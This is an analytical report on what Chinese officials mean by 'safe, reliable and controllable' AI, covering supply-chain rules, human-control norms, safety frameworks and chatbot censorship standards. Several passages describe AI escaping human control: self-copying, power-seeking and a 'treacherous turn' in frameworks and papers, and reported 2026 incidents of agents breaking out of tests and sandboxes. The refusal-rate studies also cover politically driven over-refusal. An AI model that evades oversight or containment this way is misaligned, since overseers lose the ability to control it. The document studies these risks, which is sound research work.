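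The right to control the product means that the user operates it independently and the supplier does not control or manipulate it over the network without permission. The supplier would violate this right if it logged in without permission and changed how the system calculates doses.

The user's right to choose products includes continuity of supply. A supplier must not exploit a customer's dependence on it, for instance by withdrawing reasonable security support, forcing an update or maliciously cutting off deliveries. A supplier would violate this right if it threatened to stop fixing security flaws unless a hospital bought a more expensive version.

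An evaluation starts when a user applies for one. The evaluators collect samples and documents from the supplier, draw up a plan, inspect the product on site and analyse the results. For some products, they first check an item that can end the evaluation. For central processors, for example, this item can be intellectual property. If a court has found that the supplier infringed someone's rights and the supplier has not dealt with the matter properly, the processor scores zero and the evaluation ends.

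Otherwise they assess each stage of the product's life. They look at its development and production, where a central concern is whether the product does what the supplier claims. They then check whether the supplier can keep delivering, including whether its core team is stable. They ask whether the important components are themselves *anquan kekong* and whether every link in the supply chain can be traced. Finally, they consider how promptly the supplier provides maintenance, how long it can continue to do so and how it handles the user's data.

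None of these criteria requires a Chinese supplier, and a Chinese company could violate all three rights. The drafters also wanted the criteria to be non-discriminatory and to protect the supplier's intellectual property, apparently in response to the complaints of 2015. But the criteria can still favor Chinese suppliers. An American chipmaker, however honest and technically capable, would have a hard time persuading an evaluator that its supply was stable, because its government can forbid it to sell to China. The more often Washington uses export controls, the more the standard's test for continuity of supply resembles a test of nationality.

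The right to control the product is close to human control, since the hospital is supposed to be in charge of its own system. But this right protects against interference by another company, whereas human control also has to deal with a system that goes wrong by itself. Checking whether a product does what its supplier claims partly covers this, because a machine that ignores an order to stop is presumably not working as advertised. That check suits a word processor, whose functions somebody wrote down in advance, better than a system that learned its behaviour from data.

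### "Secure and reliable" as a purchasing label

*Kekao* ("reliable"), the middle word of the formula, is also used in government procurement. In December 2023 the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a state testing body, published its first list of products that had passed an evaluation as *anquan kekao* (安全可靠), "secure and reliable". The list covered central processors, operating systems and databases, all from Chinese companies, and officials were to look for products of this kind under new government purchasing standards. The list had no category for the specialised chips used to train and run AI models.

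When Xi visited Shanghai in April 2025, he asked AI developers for more products that were *anquan kekao*. He may only have meant that the products should work well and do no harm, but people in the audience who sold software to the government would have known the term as a label that a product needs before a government office may buy it.

Officials also use the words more loosely. A heading in the State Council Information Office's *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025), a white paper on national security, calls for making emerging fields *anquan kekao*. A whole field can't pass a product evaluation, so the term must mean something broader here than the procurement label.

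### Does the supply meaning carry over to AI?

The best argument for reading the phrase as a reference to supply starts from this history. By 2017, *anquan kekong* had an official definition that included supply chain risk. The Ministry of Science and Technology was one of the bodies behind the bank rules, and it later housed the office that carried out the AI plan. Its officials almost certainly knew what the term meant for banks. *Anquan kekao* later became a procurement label, so each of the formula's three words has a documented use in decisions about what to buy.

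The state of the AI industry also supports this reading. Advanced AI depends on chips that China has had difficulty obtaining, and if a foreign government can stop the deliveries, China doesn't fully control the technology in the ordinary sense of the word. Doshi and colleagues interpret Chinese telecommunications policy similarly. In their account, Xi would accept foreign technology only if it was controllable, industry ministry officials stressed that foreign networks tended not to be, and China therefore had to build its own.

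A counterargument is that China's leaders have a separate term, *zizhu kekong*, for independence from foreign suppliers, and use it when they mean that. *Zizhu kekong* and *anquan kekong* appear in neighbouring articles of the same law. In the readout of April 2025, Xi's demand for *zizhu kekong* hardware and software comes three paragraphs before the formula. China's leaders could easily have added *zizhu* to the formula at any time since 2017, but they did not.

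I think the reply refutes the claim that "controllable" AI simply means AI made in China. Xi's remark of April 2016 almost settles this by itself, because he expected some imported technology to be *anquan kekong*. The assurances to the United States are also consistent with this, but they are weaker evidence because Chinese officials had an obvious interest in giving them.

The formula may still cover supply even though it omits the word *zizhu*. The bank regulators and the drafters of the 2018 standard both explicitly treated continuity of supply as part of being *anquan kekong*, and their general definitions did not use *zizhu* either.

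How officials apply the term also matters. Whatever Xi meant in Beijing, an official choosing between two AI systems for a provincial hospital is unlikely to be criticised for picking the Chinese one. The bank rules show how quickly a broad definition can narrow when it is applied to purchasing. If leaders wanted to prevent this, they could have repeated in public what Zhao told the trade associations.

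A bigger weakness of the supply reading is that the definitions all concern products that a buyer can accept or reject, such as a bank's servers or a ministry's processors. The formula usually describes AI as a whole, or the development of AI, which nobody buys. The older meaning therefore fits some uses in the 2017 plan better than others. It suits the call for *anquan kekong* applications, because a hospital, for example, acquires an application from a supplier and has to maintain it. It suits the instruction to regulate AI's development within an *anquan kekong* range much less well.

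The bank regulators' definition may still be a good guide to the formula, though for a different reason. It requires the *risks* to be controllable, and an interruption of supply is one of the three it lists. The State Council's 2017 plan also listed dangers and then used the word *kekong*, but its list did not include foreign suppliers.

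## Human control over AI systems

The State Council's 2017 plan also did not include a machine that its operators cannot stop in its list of dangers. In 2021, an expert committee set up as a result of the plan described how people should keep control of AI systems, under a heading that included the word *kekong* ("controllable").

### The rights in the 2021 norms

The National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, which had written the eight principles of 2019, published a set of ethical norms on 25 September 2021. They are for anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI, and they begin with six basic requirements. The fourth is 确保可控可信 (*quebao kekong kexin*), "ensure that AI is controllable and trustworthy". Under it, the committee wanted people to have:

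- full power to make their own decisions
- the right to choose whether to accept a service that AI provides
- the right to leave an interaction with AI at any time
- the right to halt an AI system at any time.

The passage ends with the clause 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, which CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) translates as "Ensure that AI is always under human control."

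In a hospital, for example, a patient could refuse a machine's diagnosis and ask for a doctor's. She could also end a conversation with the hospital's chatbot at any point, and staff could stop a system that was adjusting doses. The word for "halt" is *zhongzhi* (中止), which usually means stopping something that may start again. CSET translates it as "terminate", the normal translation of a different word with the same pronunciation (终止). Strictly speaking, then, the committee gave people the power to suspend a system, though a system that stays suspended permanently poses little threat.

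The Chinese text uses *zizhu* (autonomy) here to mean the power of people who deal with AI systems to make their own decisions, not the autonomy of China or of the systems.

Other articles give companies matching duties. Suppliers must offer users a simple way out of AI mode so that they can exercise their right to leave it. Suppliers must also be ready at any time to help others intervene in a system. The committee put risk monitoring and early warning in a separate chapter for the people who plan and regulate AI. It seems to have seen containing risk as a different task from human control, or at least as a task for different people.

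The heading omits *anquan* ("safe") and *kekao* ("reliable"), so it isn't the full formula. But the committee wrote the norms to put its 2019 principles into practice, and the preamble to those principles contains the formula. When the committee spelled out *kekong* ("controllable"), it wrote about decisions, refusals and off switches, and didn't mention chips. CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (July 2021) makes a similar connection, citing Xi's 2018 study session in the opening lines of its preface.

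### A duty for developers in 2023

The clause on human control reappeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. In the Chinese foreign ministry's official English text, "R&D entities" should make AI more explainable and predictable, improve their data, "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and build technology that others can review, monitor and trace.

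The initiative omits the rights set out in 2021. In principle, a patient could have used those rights against a hospital or a software company. The initiative gives the developer a duty, but nobody in particular can demand that the developer fulfil it.

The initiative also contains the four-word version of the formula, as a goal for governments agreeing on rules and standards. It mentions human control several paragraphs later, in a passage on testing and risk levels. This placement suggests that the drafters saw human control as a job for engineers and one of several ways to make the technology controllable.

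### The Shanghai speech of July 2026

Opening the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi asked how people should get along with machines when machines begin to think, and how people can guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. He then made four points, the second headed 强化风险意识，确保安全可控, "strengthen awareness of risk and ensure *anquan kekong*".

Under that heading, Xi said AI should be a trusted tool of humanity. He said countries should take seriously both the risks within the technology and those that follow from its use. They should build systems of law, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, prevent abuse, and ensure that AI is always under human control. The Chinese wording of this last clause is identical to that of the 2021 clause.

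In one further sentence, Xi asked countries to oppose stretching "national security" in AI and putting one's own security above that of others. This is almost certainly a complaint about American export controls. Supply therefore comes up under the heading *anquan kekong*, though Xi introduced it with "at the same time", as an additional point.

The full formula comes later, in a passage on China's own policy. Both passages are largely reworkings of a single sentence in the Politburo readout of April 2025:

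| | Politburo readout, April 2025 | Speech, advice to all countries, July 2026 | Speech, China's own policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | Laws, policies, rules for applications, ethical standards; monitoring, early warning, emergency response | Laws; monitoring, early warning, emergency response; prevention of abuse | Laws, policies, rules for applications, ethical standards |
| What they should ensure | AI that is *anquan, kekao, kekong* | AI that is always under human control | AI that is *anquan, kekao, kekong* |

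Xi's drafters appear to have split the old sentence in two, keeping the formula in the part about China and replacing it with the clause on human control in the part about the world. That clause follows much the same measures and the same verb, "ensure". A foreign audience didn't require a new phrase, since Xi had used the four-word version of the formula with the BRICS leaders in 2023. The simplest explanation is that the drafters considered the two phrases close in meaning.

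It is hard to say how close, because monitoring and emergency response can serve more than one goal. In 2021, human control meant that an individual could refuse, leave or halt a particular system. The measures in the speech are ones that governments apply to a whole technology, and they don't include an off switch. So the swap may show that "controllable" means human control, or that "human control" had by 2026 come to mean something like containment of risk. The speech gives some support to both readings.

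Near the end, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve measures to prevent *shikong* (失控), "loss of control". The word combines *shi*, "lose", with the *kong* of *kekong*, so it naturally describes something that stops being controllable, but it is no more precise than *kekong*. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, found no definition of *shikong* for AI in Chinese writing and had to work from general usage. In that usage, *shikong* can mean that a thing stops following set rules or people's wishes, or that people lose their ability to operate and manage it. A runaway AI fits both meanings, while a new technology that spreads faster than regulators can follow fits the second reasonably well.

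### Xinhua's version

Two days after the speech, the state news agency Xinhua published *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary by four reporters on Xi's second point, with his heading as its title. The commentary explicitly connects the phrases, which Xi had not done. It quotes his remark about a trusted tool and explains that "trusted" means ensuring that AI is *anquan, kekao, kekong*. The heading of the next part includes the clause "always under human control."

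They also kept the first half of Xi's closing sentence, about the speed of AI, but replaced its ending, about the measures against loss of control, with the formula.

Xinhua's reporters take the phrase to describe a tool that people use and put down, which supports reading it as a call for human control. But the dangers they list in the same passage are biased algorithms, feeds that trap people in their own opinions, and misuse of data, all of which can come from a machine that does exactly what its owner wants. Their commentary is also weaker evidence than Xi's speech. They know what they may write about a speech by Xi, so their reading is politically acceptable, but it may not be Xi's own.

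### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

China's regulators had been writing about the loss of human control over AI for almost two years by then. In September 2024, TC260, a committee that drafts cybersecurity standards, published the first version of a safety framework for AI under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The last of the many risks listed in the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) is that AI may become uncontrollable in the future. AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans.

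The committee classed this as an ethical risk, alongside discrimination and upheaval in traditional views on employment, fertility and education. For ethical risks as a group, it proposed little beyond checks against discrimination and emergency controls for AI in government, critical infrastructure and fields that affect public safety or health. Emergency controls would help a hospital stop a faulty dosing system, but they would do little about a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

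The same catalogue lists interruptions to the supply of chips and software under a separate heading on supply chains. The committee thus treated foreign suppliers and AI systems that escape human control as separate risks to *anquan*, and its English text calls only the AI systems "uncontrollable".

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. It keeps the same overall structure and adds detail, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, but it gives loss of control a far more prominent place. It adds a governance principle, which The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, translates as "trusted application, preventing loss of control". In its loss-of-control scenario, AI might now make a sudden and unexpected "leap" in intelligence before gathering resources and competing with humans for control.

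The new version also proposes remedies. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) cites an appendix on trustworthy AI whose first item is a human control system at critical stages, so that humans "retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, the drafters suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control".

Version 2.0 also uses the term for some risks that have little to do with AI systems disobeying people. It warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. If a chatbot gives a terrorist a recipe for a nerve agent, it has done what its user asked, but the people who were supposed to guard that knowledge have lost control of it.

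Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, a change Wang called a "major leap" (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the new principle is meant to ensure that AI's evolution remains safe, reliable and controllable. His explanation also mentioned risks to human survival and the need to keep AI firmly under human control.

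Hong's comment links the phrase to the fear of runaway AI about as directly as anyone has. The Cyberspace Administration also posted commentary of this kind on its website, so this reading has some official approval. But an official from one of the two bodies that released the framework used a close variant differently, telling China Daily of hopes for a "safe, trustworthy and controllable AI development ecosystem" that would span borders and industries. "Controllable" there describes a whole ecosystem, so it can't mean that someone could switch it off with one click.

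### The lecturer's own research

Gao Wen, who lectured to the Politburo in 2018, later co-authored a much more detailed account of how people could lose control of AI. He is the last of seven authors listed on the 2021 paper on the risks of human-level AI, which came from Peking University's computer science department. Liu, Zhang and colleagues start with a system that people can control well. In their account, the risk arises when the system designs the rules for its own further development. It may do this far more efficiently than its makers, and each improvement makes the next one easier, until people no longer understand the system.

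They didn't think testing would solve the problem. They compared people and AI to a client and an agent who acts on the client's behalf. An AI agent can work out its own strategies, so good behaviour in early tests is weak evidence of how it will behave later. They used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "treacherous turn" for the moment when an AI that has become more capable than its makers stops obeying them.

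Some of their remedies restrain the system from outside, with explicit rules for each action it may take and a monitor that interrupts it when its behaviour departs from acceptable values. The rest try to give it motives that make restraint unnecessary. They admitted that this second approach also has problems. An AI with the goal of keeping people smiling might stimulate their facial muscles, and nobody can write down the right response to every situation in advance. They concluded that an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion" would by default end in catastrophe, and that humanity should design a controlled one whose results stay within an acceptable range.

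The money came from a Chinese Academy of Engineering project on the *anquan* and *zizhu kekong* development of AI. The same project helped fund *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究* (Liu, Yang and Gao, 2021), a paper on the ethical supervision of AI in China that treats control as a more practical matter. It discusses drivers who trust an assistance system too much and give up control of the car, and a 2019 air disaster in which pilots couldn't take back control from a faulty automatic system.

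The project's title includes *zizhu kekong*, but neither paper is about buying Chinese chips. The title joins *anquan* and *zizhu kekong* with "and", so the most likely explanation is that the project had two subjects and these papers belong to the first. If so, the engineers who worked on both subjects treated human control as part of safety and reserved *zizhu kekong* for independence, much as the lawmakers of 2015 had kept their two terms separate.

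The papers are limited evidence of what the formula means. They appeared more than two years after the lecture, the project number dates from 2019, and the last of seven authors may not have written the passages on treachery. But they do show that the scientist whom the party chose to brief its leaders on AI was willing to sign a warning about losing control of it. The paper on human-level AI also includes a complaint that Chinese researchers were neglecting the safety of such systems, which resembles Xi's remark to the Politburo that China's research on AI safety was relatively weak.

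### Weapons

In arms diplomacy, human control has a longer history and a more exact meaning. At United Nations talks in Geneva in 2022, Chinese diplomats proposed dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An acceptable weapon could be highly autonomous as long as it remained under human control and people could suspend it at any time. The power to suspend a weapon closely resembles the right to halt a system in the 2021 norms. China's test for acceptable weapons is permissive, because a drone that picks its own targets could pass if somebody can call it off.

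In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement covers a single decision, and it is roughly known who makes it. Few Chinese statements on AI are as specific. In its 2023 initiative, China only asks countries, especially major ones, to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI. Sun Lei, China's deputy representative at the United Nations, made a similar appeal in September 2026. According to The Straits Times, he wanted to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race.

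These statements show that Chinese officials can write precisely about human control, but they have not explained the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" as precisely.

### "Signs" of escape

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, published an essay on the global governance of AI under the name Qing Yuan. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) says that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints (已有脱离人类约束的迹象). It adds that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. The 2025 framework had said only that nobody could rule such things out in the future.

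Qing gave no examples, though there had already been some in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a British government institute's sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it during testing. Citing both incidents would have meant admitting that Chinese AI was part of the problem.

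The warning of a threat to all of humanity is also convenient for a government that wants other countries to cooperate with it. The warning comes at the end of a paragraph on risks that cross borders, and Qing concluded from these risks that no country can manage alone. The essay then criticises countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs.

That explanation alone is too cynical, because *Qiushi* is above all a journal for party officials, and a milder warning would have supported the same conclusion. Its website also repeated the passage in a shorter article on 27 November, so the editors evidently didn't consider it a mistake. Qing's proposals are a better reason for doubt, because they lack the urgency one would expect if models were already slipping their constraints. The essay repeats Xi's clause about human control and his list of monitoring and response systems, but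 it suggests that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

### Soft rules and foreign audiences

None of the texts that describe human control in detail has the force of law. CSET's translators noted that the 2021 norms contain no means of enforcement or punishments. A few months earlier, Gao and his co-authors had called ethical norms in general "soft measures" without the state's coercive power behind them. The framework is also guidance. According to Sheehan and Singer, control over politically sensitive content has been the main reason for the AI rules that do bind companies.

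Enforcement strongly affects what Chinese laboratories do. It matters less to what "controllable" means, since a speed limit that no police officer enforces is still about speed. But companies learn what official words mean from the consequences of ignoring them. If regulators punish a firm for a forbidden answer and never for a missing off switch, its engineers will soon take "controllable" to mean control over what the system says rather than the ability to shut it down.

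Guidance in China can also lead quickly to work on technical standards. Sheehan and Singer point out that the standards committee drafted a plan for technical standards four months after the first framework, and asked for help with a standard on grading risks ten days after the second. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. These bodies expect developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour.

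The other common doubt is that Chinese officials write about human control mainly for foreigners. Xi announced the 2023 initiative to foreign leaders, and China's ambassador then had it circulated at the United Nations. The Shanghai speech was for an international conference. Both Politburo readouts, from meetings where Xi was speaking to his own colleagues, include the formula but omit the clause on human control.

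The 2021 norms are the best evidence that the idea of human control is domestic in origin, even if Xi himself has stated it most plainly to foreigners. Chinese experts wrote the norms in Chinese for Chinese companies and officials, two years before the clause reached an international audience. The evidence from the second framework is more mixed. Regulators released it with an official English translation, but they did so during China's own cybersecurity week rather than waiting a week for the United Nations General Assembly. Sheehan and Singer judge that its main audience is domestic, and the Chinese standards that have come from it support their view.

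### Which humans?

"Human control" specifies a controller, which the formula doesn't, but that controller is a very large group. The 2021 norms use the same word, *renlei* (人类), "humans" or "humanity", for everyone who holds the four rights. Yet those rights suit different people. In a hospital, for example, any patient can refuse a service or end a conversation. If any patient could also halt the whole hospital's system, the others would have good reason to object. The right to halt it presumably belongs to whoever runs the system, though the committee didn't say so.

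The committee also did not say who prevails when people disagree. A patient may want the system off, the hospital may want it on, and a regulator may want to change what it does. The system is under human control whichever of them prevails. The committee told officials to define the limits of their power over AI and not to use that power improperly against people's rights, but the norms give a patient no way to enforce these instructions.

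The agent guidelines of 2026 are more specific and call for users to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. This helps a person whose agent is about to book the wrong flight, but it helps less when somebody else's system is watching or assessing a person, because she isn't its user.

Sheehan and Singer describe the fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". For the party, the two do not conflict, because a system that no human controls is also outside the party's control. A system that reliably carries out an official's orders would fully satisfy the clause on human control, whatever the orders were.

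Human control seems to include state control over content. Under their heading about human control, Xinhua's reporters cited China's rules for AI-generated images, voices and text, which let the state decide what AI systems may produce.

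## State control over what AI systems say

Chatbots open to the Chinese public must give politically acceptable answers. The main rules requiring this, a 2023 regulation and a 2025 national standard, both treat the politics of an answer as a matter of *anquan* (safety or security). The word *kekong* ("controllable") is much rarer in them.

### How the internet regulator took over

When the State Council put the phrase into its AI plan in 2017, the officials in charge of AI had little to do with censorship. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that the Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the plan, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, played only a marginal role. Leaders then thought of AI mainly as face recognition, speech recognition and factory automation, which don't generate opinions.

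By 2020 algorithms were choosing the news and videos that hundreds of millions of people saw, and a personalised feed could push aside the stories that the party wanted everyone to read. The CAC responded with rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, and on deepfakes, in force from January 2023. Some of the requirements were too vague to enforce, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy". But the rules gave the CAC a registration system for algorithms and some experience dealing with AI companies, and it used both after ChatGPT appeared.

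In April 2023, the CAC's first draft of rules for generative AI would have made companies guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and output, which no company could do. After scholars objected publicly and Baidu lobbied in private, the final version only requires companies to take "effective measures" to improve those qualities in their training data.

Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023, requires anyone who provides or uses such a service to uphold "core socialist values", the party's official list of civic virtues. AI may not produce content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The same clause bans pornography, false and harmful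 information, and content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. Article 9 makes the company providing the service legally responsible as the producer of the content.

### From training data to release

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025, turns these limits into procedures. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. Like the 2018 standard on controllable products, it is only recommended. But it is meant to support the filing and testing of chatbots, so a company that wants to launch one has a strong reason to follow it.

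Before a company collects data from a source such as a website, it has to check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it must not collect from that source. It checks again after collecting. It may use foreign sources, which here include Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, but must combine them "reasonably" with domestic ones. Then it filters everything, using keywords, software classifiers and human spot checks. The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries, and the company should update it every week. When assessors read a random sample of at least 4,000 items, at least 96% should be clean.

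During training, the company must treat safety as one of the main measures of the quality of the model's answers. One method the drafters suggest is to collect questions that provoke risky answers, use them to improve the model, and test it again.

For the main test, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions in every language the service supports and refreshes it at least once a month. The questions cover 31 listed risks. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions for people to judge and at least 1,000 for software to judge, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The main text requires this pass mark, while the size of the question bank comes from an appendix "for reference".

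Refusals are tested separately, using two more banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. The second contains questions it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. The second bank must include questions about China's system, image, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses to discuss China instead of discussing it within the limits.

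The company must then file the service with the CAC if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", a description broad enough to cover most public chatbots. According to a guide from the Guangzhou city government, the company applies to the regulator's provincial office, which passes the application to the national office, and approved services receive a number on a public list. A hospital that built its chatbot on another organisation's approved model would only have to register it. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites official figures showing that 238 services completed the filing process in 2024. Pan and Xu describe "filing" (*bei'an*, 备案) as government approval before release, although the term suggests that a company only informs the regulator.

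State control continues after a service launches. The company must screen what users type, suspend those who keep entering forbidden material, and employ monitoring staff whose duties include keeping up with national policy. Even a model that runs on a phone must check its answers against a keyword list and update the list when the phone is online. Under the 2023 measures, a company that discovers illegal output must stop generating it, delete it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Officials can demand an explanation of the training data and the algorithm, and can suspend a service if the company refuses to make corrections.

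### Which of the 31 risks are political

The drafters sorted the risks into five groups and put violations of core socialist values first.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum number of test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 450 |
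| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Invasion of privacy, defamation, harm to health | 140 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 40 |

Most of the last four groups cover legal risks that companies also face in Europe and the United States, such as court cases over discrimination, breach of copyright and defamation. One exception is that an answer in a sensitive service counts as inaccurate if it departs grossly from either scientific knowledge or "mainstream perception".

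Three risks in the first group are openly political: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or threats to social stability. Many governments also try to suppress terrorist propaganda, incitement to ethnic hatred and some pornography. But these categories can cover more than their names suggest. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, examined sample questions that one of the main drafting bodies had helped to write. In them, academic research and public art could count as "terrorism and extremism".

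Regulators appear to give politics more weight than its share of the test questions suggests. The three plainly political risks together need only 150 of the 2,000 questions, but Singer and Sheehan, quoted by Pan and Xu, report that special CAC teams audited Chinese models with "a strong focus" on their answers to politically sensitive questions. In its public account of the results of a campaign against the misuse of AI from April to July 2025, the CAC credited companies such as 360, a security firm, with more accurate blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content.

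The same priorities apply to training data. CSET notes in its translation of a draft companion standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, that "safety" in the standard includes censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule.

### A question about Uyghur culture

In 2025 China Media Project asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang, in China's far west. The sample set puts efforts to preserve their culture under "undermining national unity".

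On a question like this, a company is safest if its chatbot talks about Uyghur culture without recommending anything the state might dislike. An assessor may mark an answer that recommends a programme run by Uyghur exiles as a threat to national unity, but may also object to a refusal on the grounds that the chatbot should be able to discuss ethnic groups and culture.

DeepSeek's R1 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 gave such an answer, naming no programmes and stating that the government was working hard to preserve the traditional cultures of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes, but added government-sponsored ones and recommended appreciating Uyghur culture within the limits of national unity and social harmony. No official example of a correct answer is public, so the replies of approved systems are the best available guide to what the rules favour.

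### What Chinese models refuse and what they distort

In one of the most detailed comparisons, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating the set in 100 separate conversations for nearly every model. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked.

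When asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek also gave a completely inaccurate answer about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models in that comparison. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. According to Pan and Xu, the models most often refused questions about democratic movements and ethnic issues, and seldom refused questions about leaders and policies.

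Besides regulation, training data may explain why Chinese models leave some things out. They learn from an already censored Chinese internet, and may not mention a protest because it was missing from their training data. American models learn from some of the same material. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper in *Nature* which found that several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates of 3% to nearly 10%.

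Pan and Xu examined whether training data alone explained the refusals. If it did, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the 2023 measures took effect. This is consistent with the measures making models more cautious, but ChatGLM's academic origins could explain its openness equally well. Pan and Xu say they did not establish cause and effect. Three of their four Chinese models also date from 2023.

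Refusal rates measured in newer models depend heavily on what counts as a refusal. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) covered 646 sensitive topics, and DeepSeek returned an error or an empty answer for only 12 of them, under 2%. Pan and Xu also counted apologies and statements that the model could not help. *Information Suppression* found much more censorship in which DeepSeek answered but left out critical material and used the official framing instead. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) covered a much wider range of subjects from July to September 2025 and found that DeepSeek refused about 2.5% of prompts in English and 2.7% in Chinese, with refusals strongly concentrated on topics that are sensitive in China.

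Chinese models also differ widely from one another. *R1dacted* (2025) gave Alibaba's QwQ-32B the 10,030 prompts it had used to study censorship in DeepSeek's R1, and QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13. But a model that answers may still be following the official line. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with ten questions on the sovereignty of Taiwan, and all six Chinese models failed. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek's R1 scored zero in both Chinese and English, and R1's reasoning included the need to convey the "One China principle" accurately. Ten questions are a coarse measure, but a score of zero in both languages is unlikely to be due to chance.

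The most recent figures come from July 2026. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how often 19 models complied with requests involving harmless political claims and with requests involving criticism of China that also appears in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest drop in compliance, from 96% for the harmless claims to 18% for the criticism. Ten models had drops of under 10 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often with requests involving the criticism than with those involving the harmless claims.

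Models made outside China also refuse political requests. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* looked at requests for flyers and poems critical of governments, and warned that many major models could be spreading particular governments' restrictions on speech. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about those from other regions, but some of the refusals it counted, across all models, were only statements that the model did not know the person. Chinese models differ from others in how large the gap is between their refusals on Chinese politics and on other politics, and in being subject to rules that require such a gap.

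### Have regulators called content "controllable"?

The closest thing to such a statement dates from July 2023, shortly before the measures came out. The Financial Times reported then that the CAC wanted companies to obtain a licence before releasing generative models. According to TechNode's summary (2023), the authorities were focusing on homegrown "reliable and controllable" models because of the amount of data that large models need. Kliment's *China to require AI licenses* attributes those two adjectives to the regulator itself. China Economic Review's *China drawing up tighter AI rules* describes the licensing plan as a compromise between encouraging AI and controlling content, but does not include the phrase.

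This evidence is thin because it consists of short English summaries of a newspaper report, and the adjectives describe models or the technology as a whole rather than a model's answers. "Homegrown" also suggests control over supply at least as much as censorship.

*Kekong* ("controllable") does not occur in the 2023 measures or in the official questions and answers on them, where regulators justified the measures by pointing to false information, misuse of personal information, weak data security and bias. The word "controllable" is also absent from the requirements of the 2025 standard in CSET's translation.

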